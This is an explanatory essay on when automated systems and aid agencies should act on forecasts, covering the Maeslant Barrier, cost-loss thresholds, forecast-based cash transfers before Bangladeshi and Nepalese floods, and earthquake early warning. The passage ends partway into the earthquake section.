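# When AI Agents Should Act on Predictions Before Events Are Confirmed

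## When acting on a forecast is better than waiting

Some automated systems act on a forecast before the event happens. One is the Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam from the North Sea with two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, on the shipping channel near Hoek van Holland. A computer closes the gates when it predicts that the water will be more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres above it near Dordrecht. The reference level is close to the average level of the North Sea. Nobody has to give the order, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, but a crew is on hand to watch and step in if necessary.

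The gates first closed under this rule on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official report on the storm, gives the timetable. At about 01:00 the computer paged the crew, with the closing expected at 20:10. The port got an advance warning at 12:10 and a request to halt shipping at 16:30. The signals at the barrier turned red at 18:30, the gates floated out at 20:10 as planned, and by about 21:30 both lay on the bottom of the channel. The crew's job was to intervene if the computer broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision. Neither happened, and the channel reopened to ships shortly before 05:00.

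The published forecast for Rotterdam that night was 3.00 metres, but the water there peaked at 2.44. Most of the gap arose because the agency's forecasts assume the barrier's gates are open, and the closed gates kept the tide out. At Hoek van Holland, on the sea side, the forecast was 3.10 metres and the sea reached 3.13. So the forecast was good, and acting on it made it look wrong in Rotterdam. This problem gets much worse when the forecast is about what people will do.

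The barrier illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts an action when a forecast rises above a stated level, called the threshold. The threshold was three metres for the barrier, but in many other systems it is a probability. Lead time is the time between the forecast and the event, which was most of a day for Storm Pia. A false alarm is an action taken for an event that would not have happened even if the system had done nothing, so the low reading in Rotterdam does not make the closure a false alarm. A miss is an event that happens without the system having acted. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs, so it should rain on about 30 of 100 days with a stated 30% chance of rain. An action is reversible if someone can undo it and the disruption is small compared with the harm it guards against.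 Closing the barrier stopped ships for some ten hours, which is a real disruption to a port but much less harmful than a flood.

A trigger also determines when not to act. In *announced closure of Delfzijl coupures will NOT go ahead*, Noorderzijlvest, the water authority for part of the northern Netherlands, cancelled a planned closure of passages through a dyke, which it had announced earlier the same morning. The new forecast was 2.85 metres, below the 3.00-metre threshold for closing them, so the port area stayed open.

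### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a standard rule for choosing how high a forecast probability must be before someone acts on it. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the idea to Ångström in 1922. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits the rule to a 1952 paper by J. C. Thompson. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a study for NASA, explains the reasoning for someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather.

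Call the cost of protecting C, the loss that protecting would avoid L, and the probability of the bad weather p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not protect pays nothing on most days and L on the others, which averages out at p × L. Protecting is therefore cheaper whenever p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

Acting is better than waiting when the forecast probability of the event is higher than C/L, where C is the cost of protecting and L is the loss it avoids. If protecting costs more than that loss, the ratio is above 1 and no forecast justifies acting.

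L is only the damage that acting would prevent, which can be much less than the total. Thompson surveyed American farms and businesses and estimated their yearly losses from weather at about $12.7 billion, of which adequate warning could have prevented $5.3 billion. A user who used the larger figure for L would set the threshold less than half as high as it should be and act far too often. Thompson also estimated that more accurate forecasts would save the country $417 million a year, and that better decisions with existing forecasts would save $322 million if users learned how uncertain each forecast was.

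Under this rule, acting is often correct even when the alarm turns out to be false. If the loss from acting is a fifth of the loss it avoids, one should act at a probability just above 0.2, even though the threatened event won't happen nearly four times in five. *False alarms and close calls* reports that 76% of US tornado warnings in 2003 were not followed by a tornado. That rate may be about right for people for whom taking shelter does well under a quarter of the harm it prevents. The usual objection is that people stop responding after enough false alarms. According to the paper, this is doubtful. If it is true, though, each false alarm makes the next warning somewhat less effective, and that harm should be counted in C.

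Another limit is that the rule minimises average expense over many decisions. Thompson pointed out that a business with little capital may fail during a run of losses before it sees the long-term benefit, and worked out a more cautious tactic that limits the worst loss.

The reasoning so far also assumes that p is well calibrated. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020), which starts from A. H. Murphy's 1969 version of the model, makes this assumption explicit. In practice, someone has to calibrate the probabilities. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the raw probabilities from a Google weather model that combines physics with a neural network were overconfident about when the Indian monsoon would begin.

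Their paper also shows how a reasonable-looking probability can be badly off. Around 18 degrees north, the chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June is 9% across all years on record, because in most years they have already begun. In years when they have not begun by then, which a farmer can easily see, the chance is 42%. With a threshold of 20%, the two figures lead to opposite choices.

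Whoever bears the consequences should set the threshold for acting. Aitken and colleagues describe two farmers who both face a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, after which a dry spell could kill the young crop. Planting may be too risky for a household that lives off the harvest, while one with a secure outside income can reasonably go ahead. A forecaster who reports only "yes" or "no" instead of the 30% makes that choice for one of them.

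Forecasters now use the rule to grade their systems. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, simulates the coming hours many times and sets p to the share of simulations in which the rain exceeds a given rate. It then scores the forecast by what a user who acted on p would have paid. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means that the user would have done as well knowing only how common the event is overall (the base rate), and a negative score means that the user would have done worse.

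This is a better test than general accuracy. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with a conventional one on simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power, and found that the models' ranking could change even between tasks that looked alike. Their explanation is that calibration matters only at the point where the better choice changes. For example, a farmer whose plants die at minus two degrees gains nothing from a forecast that distinguishes perfectly between 15 and 18. Raeth and Ludwig had to invent the costs because they could not find any weather-dependent decision for which someone had written a cost formula. I think the rule's biggest weakness in practice is that it needs two numbers that hardly anybody publishes.

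### A worked example with the option to wait

Suppose that acting costs 20 and avoids a loss of 100. Acting now is better than never acting if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 20/100, or 0.2. The forecast gives a probability of 0.3, so never acting would cost 30 on average, compared with 20 for acting now.

Waiting is usually also an option. Suppose that in a day the system will know for certain whether the event is coming, and that acting then still costs 20 but prevents only 70 of the 100 in losses. There is a 30% chance that the event is coming, in which case waiting costs 50, made up of 20 for the late action and 30 in losses it doesn't prevent. Otherwise, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore 15, compared with 20 for acting now, so waiting is the best choice even though the probability is well above the threshold for acting.

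| Choice at probability 0.3 | Calculation | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Act now | 20 in every case | 20 |
| Wait; late action avoids 70 | 0.3 × (20 + 30) | 15 |
| Wait; late action avoids 40 | 0.3 × (20 + 60) | 24 |
| Act now; half the cost comes back after a false alarm | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 | 13 |

If late action avoids only 40, waiting costs 24 and acting now is better. The two options break even when late action avoids about 53. The probability above which acting now beats waiting also depends on how much late action avoids. It is 0.4 when late action avoids 70, twice the ordinary threshold of 0.2, and 0.25 when late action avoids 40. A system that follows the simple rule and ignores the option to wait will act at too low a probability in both cases, and by a wide margin in the first.

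Being able to undo the action favors acting now. If the system can recover half of the action's cost after a false alarm, acting now costs 13 on average and beats waiting in both versions. The probability above which acting now beats never acting also falls, from 0.2 to about 0.11. I find this the most useful result in the example, since a designer who cannot improve the forecast may still be able to make the action cheaper to undo.

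The next forecast rarely brings certainty, of course. It is only somewhat better than the present one. Jewson and colleagues work through this case with an outdoor event planned for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap, cancelling on Friday costs more, and bad weather on the day costs most. On Friday the ordinary rule applies. On Thursday the organiser needs two more numbers: the chance q that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and the chance r that, if it is not, the weather turns bad anyway. Waiting then costs on average

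q × (Friday's cost) + (1 − q) × r × (the full loss),

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday only if that is cheaper.

They tested this on 2,500 simulated forecasts. When cancelling cost a tenth of the full loss on Friday and half that on Thursday, the method did better than always deciding on Thursday, always waiting for Friday, or applying the ordinary rule on both days. When cancelling on Friday cost half the full loss, applying the ordinary rule on both days did just as well with less work. Messori, Jewson and Scher later applied the method to real temperature forecasts in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (2021) and got better decisions in most settings.

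### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area of wilderness that could be developed. The owner can preserve it this year and still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it now has a value beyond this year's benefits, because the owner can use that knowledge to decide whether to build. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". An irreversible act can thus be a mistake today even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. In the example above, acting now beat never acting by 10, but it was still the wrong choice when late action could avoid 70.

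The argument for waiting assumes that the information will arrive whether or not one acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning", meaning that what a landowner learns next year does not depend on whether anyone has built on the land. Tomorrow's weather forecast likewise arrives regardless of what one does today. But a system can learn some things only by acting, and in those cases it gains no information by waiting.

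Arrow and Fisher favour keeping choices open, which sometimes requires acting early because doing nothing can also close them. A government can lift a pollution limit it imposed too early, but if it waits too long it may lose a lake for good. Similarly, Rijkswaterstaat can reopen the barrier's gates within hours, but nobody can undo a flood that happens because they were left open. The value of keeping options open is then a reason to close the gates early, on weaker evidence. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to consider what could not be reversed after acting needlessly and after failing to act.

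### When software works the trigger

The same calculation applies whether a person or a program acts on the forecast. But letting software act changes some of the inputs and makes it less safe to assume that errors will average out.

Because software acts quickly, it can often wait longer for better information. If it can act within a second of getting that information, it still avoids most of the loss, as in the version of the example where waiting was better. But a fast action also leaves nobody time to stop it. The crew at the Maeslant Barrier had nineteen hours between first being paged and the gates closing, so they had time to override the computer. With a lead time of a few seconds, they could not have used that power, and any checks the system needed would have had to happen before anyone switched it on.

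Software also applies one rule to many people. In 2025 an Indian government programme sent monsoon forecasts by Aitken and colleagues to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The messages gave probabilities, and each farmer decided what to do. A program that made the planting decisions itself would have needed a value for C/L, and without data on each household's circumstances, it would have had to use the same value for everyone.

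Copies of one program also repeat the same error. Suppose a forecast gives 0.3 in cases where the true frequency is 0.1. With the costs from the example, acting costs 20 and doing nothing would cost 10 on average, so every such action wastes 10 on average. If a thousand people each judged the risk for themselves, some of their mistakes would cancel out, but a thousand copies of one program all make the same mistake. A single user is unlikely to notice, because seven actions in ten would be false alarms even if the 0.3 were correct, and nobody can tell that from the actual nine in ten after three or four alarms. Someone with the records of all the copies can tell quite easily, as long as the actions have not hidden what would have happened without them. Aitken and colleagues did this kind of check by testing calibration over several multi-year periods before sending anything out. They distributed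 a blend of AI models and historical statistics because the AI forecasts alone did not meet their standard.

Three questions apply to any system that acts early: how sure it has to be, given what the action costs and how much of the loss it avoids; how reversible the action is, compared with the harm; and how much acting changes the outcome that the system predicted. The Maeslant Barrier's trigger contains no probability, so the required certainty is implicit in the choice of three metres. The gates can open again by morning. Closing them changes the water level in Rotterdam but not the storm, and the gauge on the sea side still shows whether the forecast was right, a check that few other systems that act early have.

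## Cash sent before floods and cyclones

Forecast-based financing pays for disaster aid before the disaster happens. Aid organisations and their funders agree in advance on the forecast value that will trigger action, what each of them will then do, and where the money will come from. When the forecast crosses that value, the money can go out at once because nobody has to appeal to donors first. Aid workers call the wider practice anticipatory action, which can also include delivering supplies or helping people evacuate.

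They settle all this beforehand because warnings alone have often failed to prompt action. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that forecasters warned of famine in Somalia for 11 months before the United Nations declared one in July 2011. Most of the international response began only after the declaration. Nearly 260,000 people died, and the UN later said that the delay had contributed to the toll.

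After a flood, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, normally has to find out which areas the water reached, raise money and check which households suffered before it can send cash. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cash arrives two or three months after the flood. By then, families have already skipped meals, borrowed at high interest or lost their animals.

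### The Jamuna flood of July 2020

In July 2020, WFP tried sending cash before a flood along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and dates. The trigger had two stages, both based on forecasts for a single river gauge at Bahadurabad.

The first stage, a "readiness" trigger, required a more than 50% chance, forecast ten days ahead, that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days in a row. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. The forecasts came from the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and Bangladesh's own flood warning centre. The forecast probability passed 50% on 4 July.

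WFP sent no cash that day, but it began phoning people in poor households. It used existing lists because Covid restrictions prevented it from drawing up new ones. Callers checked each person's name, place of residence and mobile-money account, but didn't tell anyone that a flood was coming.

The second stage, an "activation" trigger, required a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level of 19.5 metres. A forecast met this threshold on 11 July, with the peak expected on 17 July. WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, and more than half of the households received theirs that day. Others received theirs on 15, 16, 18 or 30 July. WFP paid 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, then about $53, enough to buy a family roughly two weeks of food.

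The two stages require different levels of certainty because they start very different actions. A round of phone calls costs little, and if the flood doesn't come, the agency has an up-to-date list for the next one. It also reduces the losses from waiting for a firmer forecast, because an agency with a checked list can pay within days of getting one. In the previous section's worked example, a preparatory step that let late action avoid 70 of the losses instead of 40 would cut the average cost of the best choice from 20 to 15, so it would be worth up to 5 each time the system used it.

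The forecasts were very accurate, but the plan for paying households was weak. WFP aimed to reach 40,000 households and contacted 38,000 by phone, but paid only 23,434. To save time, it had hired only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. People whose bKash account was missing, blocked or dormant got nothing, even if they lived close to the river. Signing a contract with several companies in the dry season would probably have helped more people than any improvement in the forecast.

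### What the cash did

Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and a comparison group of 2,235 that it had excluded because of their bKash accounts. All the households came from the same lists, and many came from the same villages. They were interviewed by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

The cash seems to have changed what people did before the water peaked. About 59% of the households that received it took some step to prepare, compared with 53% of the others, and 21% moved livestock to safety, compared with 17%. The recipients also lost somewhat fewer animals and crops. Three months later, 84% of them said their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80% of the others. Their average life satisfaction was about 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.0, so they were still doing very badly.

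The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a second, smaller survey, 29% of households that received no cash said an adult had gone at least a whole day without eating, compared with about 11% of households that received it. That is a big difference for $53, though people were answering in late December about events in July.

It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Accounts go dormant when the owner changes a SIM card, enters the wrong PIN or doesn't use the account for six months. Pople and colleagues argue that such lapses have little to do with how well off a family is, and 97% of the sample had access to a mobile wallet. But a family that keeps its account active may also be better organised, or have relatives in the city who send money. Slightly fewer of the paid respondents had no schooling (51%, compared with 53%), and nobody had recorded the families' income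 or wealth before the flood.

The researchers tested this as far as their data allowed. Among respondents without schooling, the welfare gains were about the same, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant. When they looked only at people paid on 14 July, who had no time to repair a dormant account after the phone call, the results barely changed. The second test rules out one kind of selection, but it cannot show that people with dormant accounts were otherwise like their neighbours.

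The cash had no clear effect on how well adults ate after three months but a large one after five, when children's meals and life satisfaction no longer differed between paid and unpaid households. This delay looks odd because the cash was only enough for two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues suggest that paid families avoided some of the cutbacks that others had to make and recovered better. Another possible explanation is that the second survey drew a new sample of paid households and covered only areas that WFP had not chosen for further cash after the flood.

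The payment may also have worked as a warning. Only 60% of the unpaid households said they had received any early warning, and the paid households were slightly more likely to say they had. People who received money from WFP in mid-July could have inferred that somebody expected serious trouble. If so, a text message would have achieved part of the effect at almost no cost.

Even if the estimates are right, they compare early cash with no cash. But someone deciding whether to act on a forecast needs to know whether early cash is better than the same cash sent later.

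### Early cash compared with later cash

Christian and colleagues tested the timing of cash aid with WFP in a randomised trial in two countries. They assigned whole villages to receive cash either around the time of the flood or after it. In Bangladesh, a third group received it later still. Everyone got a flood warning, and everyone within a country got the same amount of cash. The design delays help to some villages without refusing it to any, which makes it useful for testing other systems that act early.

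| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Households in first survey | 2,212 | 4,721 |
| Payment per household | about $115 | about $41 |
| Flood peak | 9 October | 6 July |
| Early cash | from 11 October | from 4 July |
| Later cash | late November | early August |
| Last group | none | 6 September |

The first survey took place when only the early group had been paid. Across both countries, its diet scored 2.4% higher for variety and quality, a borderline statistically significant result. It relied about 7% less on measures such as eating smaller meals. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were lower by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), and life satisfaction was higher by almost a fifth of one. In Bangladesh, the early group had also borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more.

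Once the later group had also been paid, the two groups looked alike. That could mean that both were benefiting equally, or that the early benefit had worn off and the later cash did little. In Bangladesh, the early group could also be compared with a third group that was still waiting for its money in mid-August. Six weeks after being paid, the early group was still eating better than the third group, by about as much as in the first survey, so the early benefit had not worn off. By the final surveys, after everyone had received cash, the groups barely differed.

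Christian and colleagues conclude that early payment is a pure gain, since the early group was better off at first and no worse off later. This seems right for the people who received it. But the gain was a few easier weeks during and after a flood, and the trial found no lasting effects on assets, farming or migration. Anyone who argues that early cash keeps families from falling into long-term poverty will need other evidence.

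The Nepalese part of the trial tested very quick relief rather than payment before the peak. The trigger fired on 8 October and the river peaked the next day, before any of the cash arrived. About 46% of the early group got its cash three days after the peak, and over 90% within two weeks, so nobody could have used the money to move livestock before the water came. Diets improved more in Nepal than in Bangladesh, where the cash arrived before the peak, but the Nepalese payment was almost three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that paying before the peak is useless.

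The paper gives two dates for the Bangladesh trigger. Its description of the triggers gives 4 July 2024 and dates a 16 July satellite image to 12 days after the trigger. Its survey timeline gives 18 June. The July date fits better with the statement that the early group received cash within days of the trigger. Alternatively, a readiness stage may have begun in June and activation followed in July, as in 2020. Either way, payments started two days before the peak, so the comparison between the groups is still valid. It is unclear whether the system paid on the day of the trigger or 16 days later.

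Early aid doesn't always produce a measurable benefit. In January 2022 the Mozambique Red Cross gave household supplies to 855 people in Mocuba district because of tropical storm Ana. Researchers later matched recipients with similar people who had received nothing. The Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports no significant difference between the two groups in health or lost belongings. With so few people, the study could easily have missed effects as small as those in Bangladesh. Goods are also less flexible than cash, which a family can spend on a boat fare or rice.

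### What a false alarm costs

Neither study measured the cost of a false alarm, because both followed floods that came. The trial also didn't test how acting early affects the choice of recipients, because WFP picked the recipients in every group before the flood. In normal relief work, it would first look at who had been hit, so it could send money to the villages that flooded. An agency that acts on a forecast will pay some families who stay dry and miss others who are flooded.

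Pople and colleagues point out that a payment in a year without a flood still goes to poor people, most of whom will spend it on food. Nobody can take the cash back, but the good it does limits the harm of a false alarm, much as being able to reverse the payment would.

A small calculation shows how much this matters for the threshold. Let the value of a payment made after a flood be 1. Let a be the value of the same payment made just before a flood, and c its value when no flood comes. An agency that waits either pays after the flood or keeps the money for another one, and gets 1 in both cases. If it pays early when the probability of a flood is p, it gets a with probability p and c otherwise. Paying early is therefore better if p × a + (1 − p) × c is greater than 1, which means

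p > (1 − c)/(a − c).

Suppose cash sent before a flood is worth 1.3 times as much as cash sent after it. If early cash is still worth 0.8 times as much as late cash when no flood comes, the agency should act whenever the probability of a flood is above 40%. If it is worth 0.5 times as much, the threshold rises to about 63%, and if it is worth nothing, to 77%. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the value lost when no flood comes as the cost.

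The formula can also be used to check an existing trigger. An agency that pays at a probability of 50% is right to do so only if a + c is at least 2. If c is 0.8, early cash has to be worth at least 1.2 times as much as late cash. The trial suggests that a is above 1, since the early groups were better off for some weeks and no worse off later, but it doesn't give a value for a. There is even less evidence on c. Both could be measured, but until someone measures them, the 50% in a trigger is mostly a convention.

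The calculation assumes that unspent money stays available for the next flood. If the funder takes it back at the end of the year, waiting is worth less and the agency should act on weaker forecasts. The calculation also overstates the value of paying early if a false alarm empties the fund just before a real flood.

### Setting the trigger

Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed people who design these systems and found that designers must trade off confidence against lead time, accuracy against simplicity, and adaptability against consistency. People who deliver aid tend to need long lead times and simple, adaptable rules, while funders put more weight on confidence, accuracy and consistency. A London School of Economics summary of the research uses the insurance term "basis risk" for the danger that a scheme's results don't match what its designers intended. For example,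 a scheme might pay out for a flood that never reaches the village, or fail to pay when the village floods.

The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society also acted on the Jamuna flood, but under a different rule from WFP's, and the two responses illustrate the trade-off between confidence and lead time. Its trigger was a probability of at least 50% that a one-in-ten-year flood would last for three days. The trigger was met on 24 June, and 3,789 households had their cash by 4 July, the day WFP started its phone calls. The recipients had two weeks to use the money before the river peaked.

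The order seems surprising because a one-in-ten-year flood is larger than a one-in-five-year flood, so a 50% chance of the larger one means at least a 50% chance of the smaller one. Both organisations used GloFAS, so the ten-day gap between these similar triggers must come from another part of the rules, such as the number of days ahead or the place that the forecast was for.

The extra time may have helped people evacuate. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* reports that 27% of the Red Crescent's recipients evacuated adults from their household, compared with 11% of similar families who got only the usual aid. In WFP's programme, the cash raised evacuation by about 3 percentage points. But the Red Crescent survey covered only 444 people, nearly six months after the payments, and some of its results make little sense. For example, recipients were more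 likely to say that someone had been unable to work because of the flood. The Red Crescent comparison is too weak a basis for setting a trigger.

Preparing payments faster eases the trade-off between paying early and waiting for a better forecast. In 2020 three days passed between the activation trigger and the first payments, and much of the work in those days was phoning people and checking account numbers. Software could do most of the checking. If it saved two days, WFP could pay two days earlier on the same forecast, or wait two days for a better one and still pay on the same date. Better forecasts have a similar effect. WFP's *Weathering the storm* notes that the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecast is now about as accurate as its one-day forecast was in 2002.

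#### A trigger that never fired

Preparation costs money even in a year without a disaster. Labeille and Kirby describe a programme in Turkana, Kenya, where eight International Rescue Committee staff spent six months preparing for a drought or flood. They assessed what people would need, registered 1,300 households and watched the government's forecasts. The forecasts never reached the threshold and no disaster came, so the programme sent no cash. It cost about $112,000, or $86 per registered household.

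The trigger worked as it should have, and by the definitions used here this was neither a false alarm nor a miss. The $112,000 paid for the ability to act, much like an insurance premium. Whether it was worth paying depends on how often the trigger will fire and how much the early cash will then achieve. The first season is by far the most expensive if the list and the plan remain usable for years, but the agency has to pay for much of the work again if the staff leave and the families move.

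Only consequences that still depend on the decision should affect the threshold. By the time a forecast arrives, the agency has already spent the $112,000 on preparation and can't get it back by acting, so it would be a mistake to lower the threshold just to have something to show for the money. The preparation cost matters earlier, when someone decides whether to build the system. A place that floods badly every five years can spread that cost over far more payments than one that floods every thirty. Agencies do face pressure to use a system once it exists, particularly where staff have to justify next year's budget, and fixing the threshold in advance protects against it.

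#### How sure to be before a cyclone

Cyclones raise a further difficulty because the forecast may not be a single probability. Forecasters often run a set of models, known as an ensemble, whose results differ. Averaging the results gives a single number to use in the cost-loss rule, but hides how far apart they were.

In *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth* (2026), Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer tested a tool that takes the disagreement into account. They replayed the approach of Cyclone Kenneth, which struck Mozambique in April 2019, and compared the alerts the tool would have issued with those people received at the time. According to the project's web page, LSE's *Hazard Impact Tracker*, the tool builds on a 2021 paper by Joe Roussos, Bradley and Frigg. In that paper, the three took Brian Hill's rule for decisions under uncertainty and applied it to sets of models.

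The rule first turns the models' estimates into ranges. Suppose the most trusted model gives a district a 15% chance of severe damage. With the next few models included, the estimates range from 10% to 25%, and with all of them, from 5% to 40%. Wider ranges rule out less, so the agency can be more confident in them. It might have low confidence in the 15% figure, medium confidence in the range from 10% to 25%, and high confidence in the range from 5% to 40%.

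The agency then decides how much confidence it needs, given the stakes. It may accept low confidence for a minor decision and use the 15%, but insist on high confidence when many lives are at stake and so use the whole range from 5% to 40%. How quickly the required confidence should rise with the stakes is a matter of attitude that science can't settle, and a government might reasonably leave it to public debate. But the agency can fix its answer in advance and apply it to every storm, which is better than adding an arbitrary safety margin each time.

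The last step is to choose an action using a range of probabilities. A simple, cautious method is to judge each option by its worst average result across the range. Suppose acting costs a fifth of the loss it avoids, so the ordinary threshold is 20%. An agency that accepts low confidence uses 15% and waits. One that requires medium confidence must allow for a true probability as high as 25%. At 25%, doing nothing would cost more on average than acting, so the agency acts.

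Under this method, an agency that demands more confidence acts sooner. If the cost of acting is known and modest, the uncertainty is all about what happens to people who get no help, so waiting for more certainty is less careful than it seems. The case for acting sooner would be weaker if the action could itself do serious harm, as moving hospital patients can. The low end of the range would then count against acting, because the patients might be moved for nothing.

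Bradley and colleagues found that, with the tool, even an agency with a moderate dislike of uncertainty could have acted earlier before Kenneth and might have reduced the damage considerably. This is encouraging, but a tool that prompts earlier action will nearly always look better in a replay of a storm that struck. So would a rule that raised the alarm for every storm. To find out how often the earlier alerts would be false alarms, researchers would also have to replay the storms that weakened or turned away.

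#### AI forecasts in a trigger

The Jamuna payments relied on hydrological models, which calculate how rain moves through a river basin. An AI model could replace them without any change to the list of households, the payments or the funding, but the threshold would need to be reassessed. If one model is overconfident and the other isn't, a 50% forecast from each corresponds to a different chance of flooding, and a trigger designed for the first will release payments at the wrong times with the second.

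The probabilities in a flood forecast are hard to check because severe floods are rare. A one-in-five-year flood occurs about four times in 20 years, which is too few to show whether floods follow half of the forecasts that give a 50% chance. The Indian monsoon arrives every year, so Aitken and colleagues had far more data to test their forecasts against. Testing a flood model on hundreds of rivers provides more floods, but it measures the model's average reliability, and an agency in Bangladesh needs to know how reliable the model is for the Jamuna. The test will also overstate an AI model's accuracy if the model was trained on the same floods.

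An AI model that does well on all rivers could still be valuable where there is no good local forecast. It would have the most to add in those places, but it is also hardest to check there. Bangladesh has invested in river forecasting for decades, and its floods are easier to forecast because the water takes days to arrive from upstream. Pople and colleagues warn that the benefits of early cash shrink as forecasts get worse.

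### How much aid goes out early

Less than half a percent of humanitarian funding arrives before a disaster, according to Labeille and Kirby. In 2024 a group of donors and aid agencies called on donors to raise that share to at least 5%, but most have not reached that level. Cash and vouchers of all kinds made up about a fifth of humanitarian aid in 2025, but agencies send very little of it before a disaster.

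Existing programmes now operate on a large scale. In 2024, WFP acted before 16 floods, droughts and cyclones in 13 countries and sent cash to 1.3 million households. It has activated its plans 57 times since 2019, including 11 times before cyclones. In November 2025, it gave emergency cash to 42,000 families in the Philippines in connection with Cyclone Fung-wong, according to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*.

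On 12 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey, the UN launched a platform to expand this kind of funding. FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026) gives its goal as access to more than $3 billion in risk financing, to protect 75 million people by 2030. That is about $40 a person. Six UN agencies will use the platform to share data and arrange funding in advance, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* (2026). Shared data could help with rare floods, provided the agencies also record when a trigger nearly fired and when it fired but no disaster followed.

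The two large studies in Bangladesh and Nepal found that early cash helped people eat somewhat better and feel somewhat less desperate for some weeks, at a time when this mattered a great deal to them. These findings are more modest and more believable than supporters' frequent claim that each dollar spent on early action saves up to seven. That figure is a best case, and neither study calculated such a ratio. Early action may also be cheaper to carry out. The UN fund that paid for the 2020 programme reported that the programme cost half as much to run as the response to a similar flood in 2019, and that the cash arrived about 100 days sooner.

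### The river and the damage

Sending cash before a flood or cyclone does not change the hazard itself. The Jamuna would have risen just as high in July 2020 if WFP had paid nobody. An agency can therefore check its flood forecasts against the river gauge after every season, whether or not it acted. Predictions of damage are harder to check once the agency has acted, because people who get money or a warning may move their animals and buy food. If early cash works, fewer families will go hungry than predicted, even if the prediction was correct about what would have happened without the cash.

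Agencies have good reason to define a trigger by the height of the water, as WFP did, rather than by predicted hunger. Suppose an agency used predicted hunger as its trigger and corrected its model each year against the hunger that followed. Where the cash had worked, the model would come to predict little hunger after high water, and the agency would eventually stop sending cash. It could avoid this only by keeping track of where it had paid and estimating how much hunger there would have been without the cash. Pople and colleagues could make such an estimate because of the households with dormant accounts, and Christian and colleagues could because some villages had to wait.

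But the height of the water at one gauge is only a rough guide to who will suffer. The Jamuna was forecast to peak at Bahadurabad on 17 July, but the most common date for the peak in the villages was 22 July, and some places peaked in August. A trigger that also accounted for houses, crops and savings would identify the people in danger more accurately. An agency can use the river forecast to decide when to pay and the estimate of damage to decide whom to pay.

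Even a trigger tied to the river can affect people's behaviour in small ways. In July 2020, callers told families that a future payment was possible, and some may have used the next few days to get a dormant account working again. The only harm was to the researchers' comparison. The problem would be larger if families in a flood zone came to rely on the cash and stopped saving for floods, because a flood that the trigger missed would then hurt them more than it would have before the programme existed.

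## Earthquake alerts that stop trains and warn phones

An earthquake warning comes seconds before the shaking, whereas an aid agency has days to check a flood forecast before it pays anyone. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that scientists and emergency managers can confer before most public warnings of natural hazards, but have no time to approve an earthquake alert.

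Earthquake alert systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and warn places that the damaging waves have not yet reached, as Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on Google's system, explains in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). The systems forecast how hard the ground will shake at each place. They don't try to predict earthquakes days ahead, which nobody knows how to do.

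### How an alert outruns the shaking

An earthquake starts when rock slips at one point on a fault and the slip, or rupture, spreads. The rupture sends out fast waves (P-waves), which usually do little damage, and slower ones (S-waves), which carry most of the strong shaking at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the starting point pick up the P-waves. A computer uses their readings to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then calculates the expected shaking elsewhere with a formula based on past earthquakes. The alert travels over phone and internet networks, far faster than either wave.

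An earthquake is still growing while a warning system measures it. Large and small earthquakes look the same at the start, so the system can only follow the rupture as it spreads. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning an ideal system could give if it had no delays and could recognise an earthquake's size in half the time the rupture takes to reach that size. They measured shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration of gravity, where 2% is light and 20% is very strong.

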